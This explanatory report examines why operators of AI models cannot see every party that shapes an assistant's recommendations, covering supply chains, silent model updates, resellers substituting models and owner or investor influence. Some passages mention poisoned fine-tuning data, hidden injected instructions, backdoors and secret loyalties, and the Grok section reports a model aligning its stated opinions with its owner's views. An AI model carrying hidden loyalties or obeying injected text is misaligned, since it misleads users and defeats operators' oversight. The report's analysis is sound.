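# Why operators of AI systems cannot see everyone who shapes a model's recommendations

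## How an AI recommendation is made, and what counts as influencing it

An AI recommendation is an answer in which a computer system names one option, or a short list of options, for a person choosing something such as a hotel, a supplier or a web browser. The European Union's AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, lists recommendations among the outputs of an "AI system", along with predictions, content and decisions. Many recommendations now come from assistants built on a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly estimating which word or word fragment is likely to come next.

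A business that offers such an assistant rarely builds all of it. It rents a model, connects it to outside services and adds its own instructions. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes this as a supply chain in which several organisations, linked by the data that flows between them, together produce an outcome that typically none of them controls. Each organisation can make choices that change which option the assistant recommends, and the business offering the assistant sees only some of those choices.

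### One request, from training to answer

In this hypothetical case, a travel agency runs a booking assistant on its website. A customer asks for a quiet double room in Lisbon for two nights in May, under €180 a night and near a metro station. The assistant suggests Hotel A and explains why in two sentences.

The agency is the operator, the organisation that deploys the model in its own product, and the customer is the user. The firm that trained the model and the firm that substantially retrained it for travel bookings are both developers. A host runs the retrained model on its servers and sells access to it, with web search included. Another firm, the tool owner, owns the hotel search. Other documents use some of these terms differently. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, the agency would be a "developer". In the AI Act, according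 to definitions published by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, "operator" also covers manufacturers, importers and distributors.

Long before the customer typed anything, the first developer trained the model on a very large body of text. A training program compared the model's prediction of the next fragment with the real one and adjusted the model's internal numbers, its weights, to improve the prediction. The developer then fine-tuned the model by continuing the training on a smaller set of example requests and suitable answers. Next, people or another model compared answers to the same request and rated which was better, and further training made answers like the better one more probable. Some methods turn these ratings into a reward score and train the model to maximise it, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains directly on the pairs of answers. The second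 developer repeated some of this with travel conversations.

The finished weights are stored on the host's machines, and the agency sends text to them and gets text back. Cobbe and colleagues point out that in this arrangement the model stays under the provider's control even while customers deploy it.

When the customer's message arrives, the agency's software puts a system prompt in front of it, containing standing instructions such as "recommend one hotel and mention the cancellation terms". *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the developer Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, tells the model to assume that the user may not be able to see these instructions. Similarly, OpenAI reserves the right to insert its own system messages into the conversations of a customer such as the agency, and the agency may not know they exist.

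The model may now need facts that its weights do not hold, such as which districts are quiet this spring. It can get them through retrieval, which means fetching outside text and adding it to the model's input. Web search is one form of retrieval. The model writes a query, a search service runs it, and the results are added to the conversation. How much the operator can read depends on the service. An example response in Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation shows the query and each result's address and title, but the content is encrypted. Google Cloud's *Web search* page, which covers Claude models on Google's servers, also describes encrypted results. According to a later edition of Anthropic's *Web search tool* page, the model in newer versions can also write code that discards part of the results before the rest reach it.

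A model may answer without searching the web, even when it can. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked Claude Opus 5.5 brand questions in 42 product categories with web search available, and it searched in none of them. The parties who shape an answer can therefore differ from one request to the next, depending on whether the model searches.

For rooms and prices, the assistant sends the hotel tool a structured message, known as a tool call, with the city, the dates and the price ceiling. The tool's reply goes into the conversation and the model runs again. If the tool returns six hotels out of several hundred, the agency can see those six and their order, but not the ranking rule or the hotels it left out.

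The model then writes the answer, usually by drawing each fragment at random in proportion to its estimated probability, so the same request can produce Hotel A one time and Hotel B the next. Some models write out intermediate reasoning first. OpenAI withholds that reasoning from its customers, though it may show them a summary.

| Step | Who decides | The agency's position |
|---|---|---|
| Training text, fine-tuning examples, ratings | The two developers | Cannot see |
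| Weights | The developers; the host keeps the copy in use | Cannot see |
| Instructions added above the agency's own | Developer or host | May not know they exist |
| System prompt | The agency | Writes |
| The request | The user | Reads |
| Search query and tool call | The model, from all the text so far | Reads |
| Web results | Search service and website owners | Reads addresses and titles, sometimes no more |
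| Which hotels the tool returns, and in what order | The tool owner | Reads the list, cannot see the ranking rule |
| Intermediate reasoning | The model | Reads a summary, or nothing |
| Final answer | The model | Reads |

### Black-box and white-box access

Auditors call it black-box access when a person can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access also covers the model's weights and its internal activity as it runs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access, which means information about how a system was developed: its training data, methods, documentation and internal test results.

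The agency has black-box access to the model. Most outside evaluators currently have the same access, according to the glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The agency sees more of its own product than an outsider would, because it holds the system prompt, the logs and the record of tool calls. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this position grey-box access in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026). The label can be confusing, because Casper and colleagues use it for a partial view of a model's internals, which the agency does not have.

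Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical financial advice firm whose rented assistant starts to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The cause might be poisoned fine-tuning data, a corrupted entry in the firm's document store, instructions hidden in outside text, a model update or a weakness in the tool's authorisation checks. The firm can search its logs, document store and tool records, and replay the components it controls. Only the model's provider can test whether the fine-tuning data was at fault. A regulator that sees only the outputs has to infer the cause from them, so its conclusion is the least certain of the three.

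### Influence as a comparison

To say that the tool owner "influenced" the Lisbon answer is to make a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Let *a* be the choice that a party made and *a′* another choice open to it. Keep the request and every other party's choices the same. The party's influence on the recommendation of Hotel A is then

P(Hotel A given *a*) − P(Hotel A given *a′*).

Suppose the tool owner lists Hotel A first (*a*) instead of fourth (*a′*). The agency replays the customer's request 1,000 times with each list. The model recommends Hotel A 460 times with the first list and 310 times with the second, so the influence is 0.46 − 0.31 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points. The other possible answers together lose the same 15 points. With 1,000 runs per list, the 95% margin of error is about 4 points. With 50 runs per list, it would be about 19 points, and the agency could not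 tell the effect from chance. If the host always takes the most likely next fragment, replaying one request adds little information, so the agency has to average over many different requests.

"Every other party's choices" is deliberately narrower than "everything else that happens". If the agency rewrites its system prompt, the model may send the tool a different query and get back different hotels. Both changes result from the agency's choice, so they count towards its influence.

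Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, ran comparisons of this kind on twelve models. Each model had to recommend one of five made-up hotels. The researchers set each hotel's rating, price, list position and other features at random, independently of one another, so they could measure each feature's average effect across all settings of the others. A top guest rating raised a hotel's chance of selection by 31.6 percentage points, and a high price lowered it by 30.0. Being first in the list helped about as much as a $12 cut in the nightly price, though for one model the advantage was ten times the usual size. When asked to explain their choices, the models gave reasons that only partly matched the measured effects, and they did not mention list position even though it had affected their choices. Several of the models are already old, so the method will stay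 useful longer than the figures.

The operator's own choice of model also influences recommendations, sometimes strongly. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models the same booking tasks, drawn from 179 real New York hotels. GPT-5.4 booked at a mean of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. A model's size and family were poor predictors of what it would book. Kireyev used the models' choices to estimate how much each would pay for one extra point of review score on a $250 room. The estimates were $107 for GPT-5.4, $222 for the smaller Mini and $500 for Nano, the smallest. The dollar amounts shift with the format of the question, but the models stay in the same order. An agency that switched from GPT-5.4 to Mini or Nano to save on running costs would change what its customers book, perhaps without noticing.

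One party's influence also depends on what the others have done. Five of the 28 models Kireyev tested, all small, picked the first-listed hotel in 88 to 100% of cases, whatever the hotels were like. The tool owner's ordering decides nearly every recommendation from those models, but it matters much less for most of the others. The parties' influences therefore need not add up to 100%. Influence also depends on the rival options. *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) found that well-known brands won almost every time when the products were otherwise identical, but that this dominance disappeared once the products differed in quality.

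The definition includes influence that an operator cannot measure. The agency can test some influences by rewriting its prompt, reordering the tool's list before the model receives it, or swapping one model for another. But it cannot obtain the model that the developer would have produced with different ratings, so it cannot test that part of the developer's influence, even though the influence is real.

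### Influence apart from intent, payment and harm

Researchers can get closer to the source of a recommendation when a developer publishes a copy of its model after each stage of training. Parikh used three such series of copies to trace a preference that nobody seems to have planned. When asked to name a brand in each of 42 categories, 102 models mostly named the market leader. When asked for a recommendation and then for a single pick, they converged on a different brand in 26 of the categories, such as Brooks over Nike for running shoes and Hyatt over Marriott for hotels. In all three series, the shift towards these brands came at the DPO stage and was between 11 and 24 points. Yet when Parikh searched one model's 260,000 DPO pairs for advice requests in those categories, the preferred answers named the eventual pick only three times.

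Parikh suspects the judge models that rated the answers. In the one series with a single judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, the DPO stage moved picks 8 points towards the brands that GPT-4o itself recommends (90% interval 2 to 14). If the judge caused this shift, OpenAI influenced another laboratory's recommendations, presumably without meaning to. The evidence is still slight because the work is a single-author preprint, the three series come from one laboratory, and Parikh had to query a later release of GPT-4o than the one that rated the answers. Training is known to have unplanned effects, though, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that it can inadvertently teach behaviour at odds with the company's own specification.

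Intent is hard to infer from a pattern of recommendations. When Parikh asked models to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers and other laboratories' models named it in 15%, which looks like self-promotion. But Google's models recommended Google's search engine and browser less often than other companies' models did.

A recommendation is sponsored if its subject has paid, or will pay, someone in the supply chain, whether or not the payment influences it. Suppose that Hotel A pays the tool owner for a "featured" badge, but the agency's software strips badges out before the list reaches the model. Hotel A comes up in 31% of runs with or without the badge, so the recommendation is sponsored but the payment had no influence on it. Real hotels may be making purchases like this. Firms that sell advice on getting into AI answers promote visible replies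 to guest reviews, but Baig and colleagues found that such replies changed the chance of selection by 0.1 points, statistically equivalent to zero.

Suppose Hotel A pays a commission and the tool owner moves it from fourth place to first. As in the earlier example, its chance of being recommended rises by 15 percentage points, and Hotel B's chance falls by the same amount. Whether the customer is worse off depends on the hotels. Hotel A, which is quieter and closer to the metro, might be worth 8 out of 10 to her and Hotel B 7. The paid placement then raises the expected value of the answer by 0.15 × (8 − 7) = 0.15. For another customer, who needs to park a car, Hotel A might be worth 6 and Hotel B still 7, so the same placement lowers the expected value by 0.15. The commission and the influence are the same in both cases, but only the second customer faces a conflict of interest, a situation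 in which the best answer for the user is not the best one for a party that shapes the answer.

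## The supply chain and how far along it an operator can see

When Hotel A pays the tool owner for a higher place in the list, the travel agency sees the list but not the payment. It has no contract with Hotel A and may never learn of the arrangement. To look for such conflicts of interest, an operator must first find out who is in the chain, and it can usually identify only the nearest parties.

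### Many hands and the accountability horizon

The "problem of many hands" arises when so many people contribute to an outcome that nobody can hold any one of them responsible. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996, when organisations already built software partly from components that others had written. Cobbe and colleagues argue that rented services have made the problem harder. A software vendor in 1996 assembled the parts into one product, whereas today each firm keeps control of its own part and runs it as a service for the others.

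They call the result an "algorithmic supply chain", in which the links are flows of data. A home thermostat, for example, may take forecasts from a national weather service, which takes readings from thermometers that other people own. They call the operator a "customer" or "application developer", and the firm that builds and runs the model a "provider".

A definition of the supply chain based on data leaves out an owner or lender who sends only money. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider definition that counts investment, ownership and the movement of staff as links, along with supplies of models, data and chips. This definition suits the study of recommendations better, because an owner can order a change to a model without supplying any data.

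Even without web search, different requests can involve different firms. In an example from Cobbe and colleagues, a service that detects a face in a video passes the image to a second service, which identifies the person, and the result may trigger a third service that records an alert. If no face appears, the second and third services are not used. Sometimes the full chain becomes clear only after the system has produced its answer. An operator's contracts stay the same from one request to the next, so the list of firms it pays does not reliably show which firms took part in a particular answer.

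Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of an actor's view its "accountability horizon". A firm generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with, but it may know nothing about anyone further away. Developers also have a horizon, because they cannot foresee everything their customers will do with a model, and the customers do not know how the developer trained it. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no single party knows enough about both production and use to assess the risks reliably. Their argument is conceptual and supported by examples. They did not measure how far real firms can see, so "one or two steps" is an informed estimate.

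Public records can show an operator more of its supply chain. Cen and colleagues used a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and company posts, and found about 9,700 organisations. In one entry, ByteDance gets access to OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft, and in another, OpenAI has relied on Scale AI to produce and label training data. That puts Scale AI three steps from ByteDance, further than Cobbe and colleagues expect a firm to see. The entries come from documents with different dates, so the four companies may never have formed one chain at the same time.

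The individual entries seem fairly accurate. The researchers tried to check 50 of them against their sources. They confirmed 45 in full and could not check the source for four of the other five. Coverage is the larger weakness. The map omits private deals, so a secret commission would not appear in it, and it is densest around the 36 model providers from which the search began.

### Why knowledge does not travel down the chain

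*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a firm that uses AI may not know about a risk created upstream. A supplier may know of the risk and keep it confidential. The supplier may be unaware of it. Or the risk may arise only when two suppliers' technologies interact.

Each of these can happen to the travel agency. The tool owner knows about Hotel A's commission and has a commercial reason not to disclose it. A developer whose training shifts a model from Marriott to Hyatt may not have noticed the shift. An interaction could occur if the tool owner lists hotels alphabetically and the agency switches from a model that weighs the whole list to one of the small models that nearly always pick the first hotel. The alphabetical order, which mattered little before the switch, would then largely determine the bookings, although neither supplier had changed anything.

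The division of labour among engineers adds to the silence. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023). The engineers often thought that the questions in guidelines on responsible AI were beyond their power or outside their job, and left them to whoever came earlier or later in the chain. Modular work makes this attitude easy to defend. A module is useful because its maker does not need to know how everyone else will use it, so each maker can answer honestly for the module and disclaim responsibility for the finished product. The interviews are evidence of how engineers see their responsibilities, but not of how often problems went unfixed as a result.

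*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the outcome as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each participant can plausibly blame another. Contracts reinforce this environment. According to Cobbe and colleagues, providers typically offer smaller customers standard terms that disclaim liability for what happens through the service and reserve the right to change or withdraw it.

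### The argument in four premises

These observations support a general argument about what an operator can know:

1. Many parties can change which option an assistant recommends.
2. An operator mostly sees only the parties it contracts with.
3. A recommendation does not identify the choices that produced it.
4. What upstream parties disclose is partial, and outsiders can seldom check it.

If all four are true, an operator cannot list every party that shapes its assistant's recommendations, or be confident that the parties it misses have little influence.

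The experiments with hotel lists and swapped models support the first premise. To illustrate the third, suppose Hotel A's share of recommendations rises from 31% to 46%. The tool owner may have moved it up the list, the developer may have released a new version of the model, or the host may have added an instruction. The agency's logs can confirm or rule out the first explanation, but the other two changes can produce exactly the same text. The agency also cannot rely on the model's own account of its reasons, as the hotel experiments showed.

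*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) provides evidence for the fourth premise. The paper examines nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Seven of the nine publish quantitative safety results, but none of them gives outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request is the one those results describe. One person did the scoring, using public documents and ordinary access to the services, and a co-author then audited the evidence.

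The second premise is the least secure, because facts about distant suppliers sometimes leak or appear in the press. The conclusion is also only about what can be known. A supplier that nobody can see may have no influence on the recommendations, or may improve them.

### The case of Composer 2

In March 2026 Cursor, which sells an AI programming tool, launched a coding model called Composer 2. The launch post did not say that Cursor had built it on another company's model. According to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*, a developer named Fynn then reported on X that a response from Cursor's service contained an internal identifier referring to Kimi K2.5. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, makes Kimi K2.5 and publishes its weights for others to download.

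Cursor confirmed the finding. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, said about a quarter of the computing power used for the final model went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, acknowledged the omission and said the company would be clearer about the origins of future models.

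In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership. Fireworks supplied a hosted platform for running the model and for reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good outputs. At least two companies besides Cursor therefore contributed to the product, and the launch post had not mentioned Moonshot.

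A business customer that relied on the post would have known only about Cursor, so it could not have applied any purchasing rules that restricted models from particular countries or developers. A customer who thought to inspect the service's responses might have found the identifier, as Fynn did, but a company can easily remove such an identifier. The customer would also have learned only the base model's name, and nothing about its training data or about Fireworks. The code the model wrote offered no obvious clue to the base, since users identified it from a label.

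Robinson's figure comes from Cursor alone, and it does not measure Moonshot's influence. A coding model makes a recommendation whenever it chooses a software library or cloud service for a project. Measuring the base model's influence on that choice would require comparing Composer 2 with a model that Cursor had trained in the same way on a different base. Shares of computing power cannot replace that comparison, because even the comparatively brief DPO stage shifted recommendations in the brand experiments.

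When Composer 2.5 followed on 18 May 2026, Cursor's launch post did name Kimi K2.5 as the base, according to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that quotes the post. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, also identifies the base. Cursor's customers could by then see one step further along the supply chain because a curious outsider had looked into it. Digital Applied still described the question of attribution under Kimi's licence as publicly unresolved.

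### When the model behind a name changes

Even a correct list of suppliers can go out of date. A supplier may cut off a customer, as Anthropic did in July 2025 when it revoked OpenAI's access to its models under a clause about competing products. Hosts may also keep the same model for different lengths of time. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon Bedrock listed it for another 143 days.

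Affected customers can at least see these changes, but others leave the model's name unchanged. Abraham and Bucknall define a "silent update" as a change that materially affects what users receive and is made without corresponding public disclosure. A silent update need not involve the model's weights, since a new system prompt or safety filter can also alter the answers.

A more drastic change is what Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, call model substitution, in which a provider covertly runs a different model from the one it advertises and bills for. It may do this to save money or to move requests away from a busy server. Hosts may also make milder changes, such as quantising a model, which means storing its weights with less numerical precision so that it runs more cheaply. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) adds other possibilities,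 including extra fine-tuning, rewritten prompts and routing to a related variant.

Some companies announce when an existing model name starts to refer to a different model. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases over nineteen months. In January 2026 the host Together AI redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion parameters, and recorded this in its changelog. Software that called the old name would have kept working, so an operator that did not read the changelog could have gone on believing it was using the model it had chosen.

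Other changes are unannounced. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the same one-letter prompt every hour to 189 endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a particular model). Over more than four months, they detected 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Fireworks had nine on 14 endpoints, while OpenAI had none on 19.

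The researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. Fireworks and xAI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Without these details, outsiders cannot tell whether a provider replaced the model or changed the hardware or software that runs it, so the 37 cases cannot all be counted as model substitutions. All but three involved models with published weights, which an operator might have expected to be more stable because anyone can download the original.

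*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), partly by the same researchers, found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days, or about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. This rate is not directly comparable with the earlier figure, because the endpoints and the threshold for counting a change were different. One of the eight changes was Together AI's Mistral redirection, which shows that the method can detect a real replacement.

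Changes at this rate complicate an operator's own experiments. Suppose the agency measures how often its assistant recommends Hotel A, rewrites the system prompt and measures again 30 days later. If changes occur at random, the chance that the endpoint also changed in that time is about 7% at the lower rate and 18% at the higher one. The agency might then credit its new prompt with an effect that the host caused. It can avoid most of this problem by alternating between the old and new prompts in tests on the same day.

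Sometimes the company in charge says it did not approve the change. Chauvin and colleagues recount that xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt three times in 2025. xAI blamed two incidents on rogue employees and one on a faulty update.

### Resellers

The strongest evidence of substitution concerns resellers that operate without the developers' permission. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls these resellers "shadow APIs". They sell access to well-known models, often at a discount and in countries where the developers do not offer it. The researchers found 17 such services and 187 academic papers that had used them. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the services.

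Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints at three of the services by comparing their answers to a fixed set of questions with those of known models. Eleven endpoints matched a model other than the one being sold. Four of these matched small open models, including two sold as GPT-5 that resembled GLM-4-9B. Another four matched a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini, so saving money cannot explain all the mismatches.

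A match of this kind is evidence but not proof. When the researchers ran the same test on endpoints they controlled, it wrongly flagged honest ones 3% of the time. If that error rate also held for the resellers, fewer than one of the 24 endpoints would fail by mistake on average, so errors alone are unlikely to explain the eleven failures.

Passing the test did not guarantee good service either. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model, but for unknown reasons they answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service.

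An operator that buys from a developer or an established host does not face the same risk, and the audit gives no rate for that market. Such an operator still faces a similar lack of proof. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website that collects people's preferences between different models' answers. The site's operators cannot verify whether a response from a proprietary model comes from the model alone or involves other processing. They also warn that some hosts may serve lower-precision versions of open models without saying so.

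### Whether buyers can manage without seeing the chain

A sceptic may reply that all supply chains are opaque and buyers manage anyway. A builder who buys steel bolts does not know, or need to know, which mine the ore came from. The grade marked on a bolt indicates its minimum strength, and anyone can test a sample by pulling it until it breaks. If the sample is strong enough, it hardly matters who made the bolts or why. On this view, an operator should test what it buys and stop worrying about distant suppliers.

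An operator can rely on a model's name much less than a buyer can rely on a bolt's grade. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 endpoints that offered the open model gpt-oss-120B. Their scores differed by 4.8 points on a combined measure of quality and by 9.5 points on a mathematics competition. The slowest responses took up to 2.9 times as long on one endpoint as on another.

Buyers who demand a particular test score instead of relying on a model's name can still receive a different model, because two models can score nearly the same. One reseller's "GPT-4o mini" resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. When Zhang and colleagues tested the two models separately on difficult science questions, GPT-4o mini scored 44.6% and Qwen scored 42.9%. On competition mathematics, they scored 14.4% and 3.3%. A buyer who had tested only with the science questions would probably have accepted the substitute.

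Recommendations are harder to specify than either. The agency can check that Hotel A is in Lisbon, has a quiet double room and costs less than €180, but all six hotels on the tool's list may meet those conditions. The commission affects the choice among acceptable hotels, so checking the conditions will not reveal it.

The agency could set a statistical standard instead. It might send 1,000 requests with equally suitable hotels in random order and require that no hotel be recommended much more often than the others. This answers part of the objection, because the agency would notice a slant towards Hotel A even without knowing who had caused it. But it would miss any slant it had not thought to test for. Unlike a bolt, a rented model can also change after delivery, and the test result would then no longer hold.

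Contracts may restrict the testing too. Abraham and Bucknall examined the terms of nine providers. Cohere's explicitly prohibit benchmarking, and five others have clauses about competing products that could plausibly cover it. It is uncertain whether any of these six providers would object to an operator testing its own assistant.

Buyers manage with some goods they cannot test because someone else inspects the supply chain and can punish violations. A shopper cannot tell from an egg whether the farm was organic, and relies on inspectors who visit the farm and on laws against false labels. An operator can use the builder's method for properties it can specify and measure. For the rest, it would need something closer to farm inspection, but none of the nine providers yet lets an outsider confirm even which model is running.

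## Owners, funders, large customers and data suppliers

An operator never pays and seldom hears from the model developer's owners and investors, its largest customers, the governments that regulate it or the suppliers of its training data. These parties act through the developer, by affecting which text it trains on, which answers its raters prefer, which instructions it adds and which customers it serves. Few of them can alter an individual answer. Public evidence shows that some owners and governments have changed models' answers, while the evidence on investors shows mainly that they could.

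### Owners

An owner can order a change to a model or appoint managers who will make one. But in the best-documented case, an owner's opinions seem to have influenced a model's answers without the owner ordering a change.

Elon Musk's company xAI released the model Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Within two days, users noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's views when they asked for its opinion. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes reproducing this at the first attempt. He asked Grok whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and demanded a one-word answer. Grok's app, which displays the model's searches and some of its intermediate reasoning, showed that it searched the web for Musk's stance and then searched the social network X for his posts on the subject. It found 10 web pages and 19 posts, and answered "Israel".

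When Howard asked about the same conflict, 54 of Grok's 64 citations concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). The news site TechCrunch then found the same pattern on other controversial topics.

Willison found no instruction in the system prompt to consult Musk's views. Grok readily reproduced the prompt and its search instructions, and neither mentioned Musk. For controversial questions, the prompt called for sources representing all sides. Willison's best guess was that the model's reasoning connected Grok to xAI and xAI to its owner, Musk, so it turned to Musk's views whenever a user asked for its own.

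The wording of the question supports this guess. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok gave a long answer with a table of arguments from both sides. A question about the best type of mango produced no search for Musk, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). The behaviour also varied between runs. Another user asked Willison's original question and saw Grok search for its own past statements and answer "Palestine".

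xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. The model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, the company wrote, and then looked for what xAI or Musk might have said in order to align itself with the company. xAI added a line to the system prompt that required independent analysis and ruled out relying on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Two days earlier, as The Decoder reported, a note in the prompt had promised "a fix to the underlying model". A new line in a prompt leaves the weights as they were, so a business that rented Grok 4 and wrote its own system prompt may not have received the correction.

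The searches show that the model looked up its owner's views, but not how much those views changed its answers. To measure that, a researcher would have to replace Musk's posts with posts taking the opposite side, repeat the question many times and compare the results. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Willison discovered the searches only because xAI's app displayed them. If xAI had left out that feature, he would have seen only the word "Israel".

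*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, uses a case matching this description as a warning. However, somebody has to give a model a secret loyalty on purpose, and xAI described what happened as an accident.

Musk has also intervened deliberately. *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (Thompson et al., 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes how, in July 2025, Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk publicly apologised for the answer and promised to fix it, and the next day's version named low fertility rates. The reporters also put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok. By 11 July its answers had moved to the right on more than half the questions, but to the left on about a third. An owner can evidently change a model's answers, though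 not always in the direction he wants. Both cases concern political opinions, and neither shows Musk changing which product or supplier Grok recommends.

### Funders

An investor may have a clearer commercial motive than an owner with political views. If the investor sells cloud services, for example, it could gain revenue when a coding assistant names its service to a customer who asks where to host a new website.

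The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, ordered five companies to answer questions about cloud providers' investments in AI developers. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (January 2025) covers three partnerships. Using public sources, the staff put Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at $13.75 billion, Amazon's in Anthropic at $8 billion and Google's in Anthropic at $2.55 billion.

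In return for their investments, the cloud companies received shares and, to varying degrees, part of the developer's revenue, rights to be consulted, exclusive or preferential treatment and possible influence through board seats. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud services, which the staff call "circular spending". The partners could also share training data and place engineers in each other's companies, and the cloud companies could build the developers' models into their own products.

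An investor could use several of these rights to influence a model's recommendations. With a consultation right, it could press for a model that handles its cloud service especially well. Shared training data could contain thousands of worked examples that use the investor's tools. Circular spending makes the developer dependent on the investor. If a developer receives $1 billion and must spend $600 million of it with the investor, it will find it difficult to move to a rival cloud, and perhaps to refuse the investor a favour. The investor has the most direct influence when it builds the model into its own product, because it then becomes an operator and can write the system prompt.

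All of this shows only an opportunity to influence recommendations. The FTC's staff studied contracts and competition, and did not test which products the models recommend. They cautioned that not every term applied to every partnership, and their information from the companies ended in September 2024, so the terms may have changed since. In his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), which Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined, Ferguson agreed with the staff only in part.

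No public evidence appears to show an investor using such a right to change a model's recommendations. Researchers could look for an effect by comparing recommendations before and after an investment. Suppose a developer's model recommends the investor's cloud service in 35% of hosting requests before the investment and 42% afterwards, while other developers' models go from 30% to 33%. The funded model has gained 7 points and the others 3, so the estimated effect of the investment is 4 points, assuming all the models would otherwise have changed by the same amount. An effect like this could arise without any request from the investor, for example if the developer's engineers use that cloud service every day and write their training examples around it.

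### Large customers and governments

A large customer can get a version of a model that other customers do not. Anthropic makes a separate set of models, Claude Gov, for national security users, and the US defence department has used them since March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) also describes how the ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. In both cases, a customer's needs changed what a model would answer, but the change did not necessarily affect other customers' assistants.

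A government can also attach conditions to everything it buys. Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". To keep the government's business, a developer that sells one model to everybody might retrain it for all its customers. It is not publicly clear whether any developer has done so.

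### The defence department's dispute with Anthropic

The most public test of a large customer's power began in autumn 2025. The defence department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every departmental contract for AI services.

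In late February Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline, which the company refused to meet. On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that his department would designate the company a supply chain risk. The department did so in March under two laws. Anthropic challenged one designation in California and the other in Washington, D.C.

The department held that the government, not a vendor, decides which lawful military operations to carry out. In a memo of 2 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael also described Claude as "a black box controlled by a hostile party" and suggested that it might conceal biases or backdoors. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation.

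Anthropic replied that it had never tried to make military decisions. It considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare and believed that existing law did not address the surveillance that AI makes possible. It also produced evidence that once Claude was running on the department's systems, Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down the model, or see the department's prompts. The government did not rebut this evidence. It then changed its argument, claiming that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" model as a later update.

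On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The law at issue concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and the judge found no articulable reason to expect sabotage from Anthropic. She concluded that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. The government conceded that Claude, as a black box, was no riskier than any other model. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), observers expected the government to appeal.

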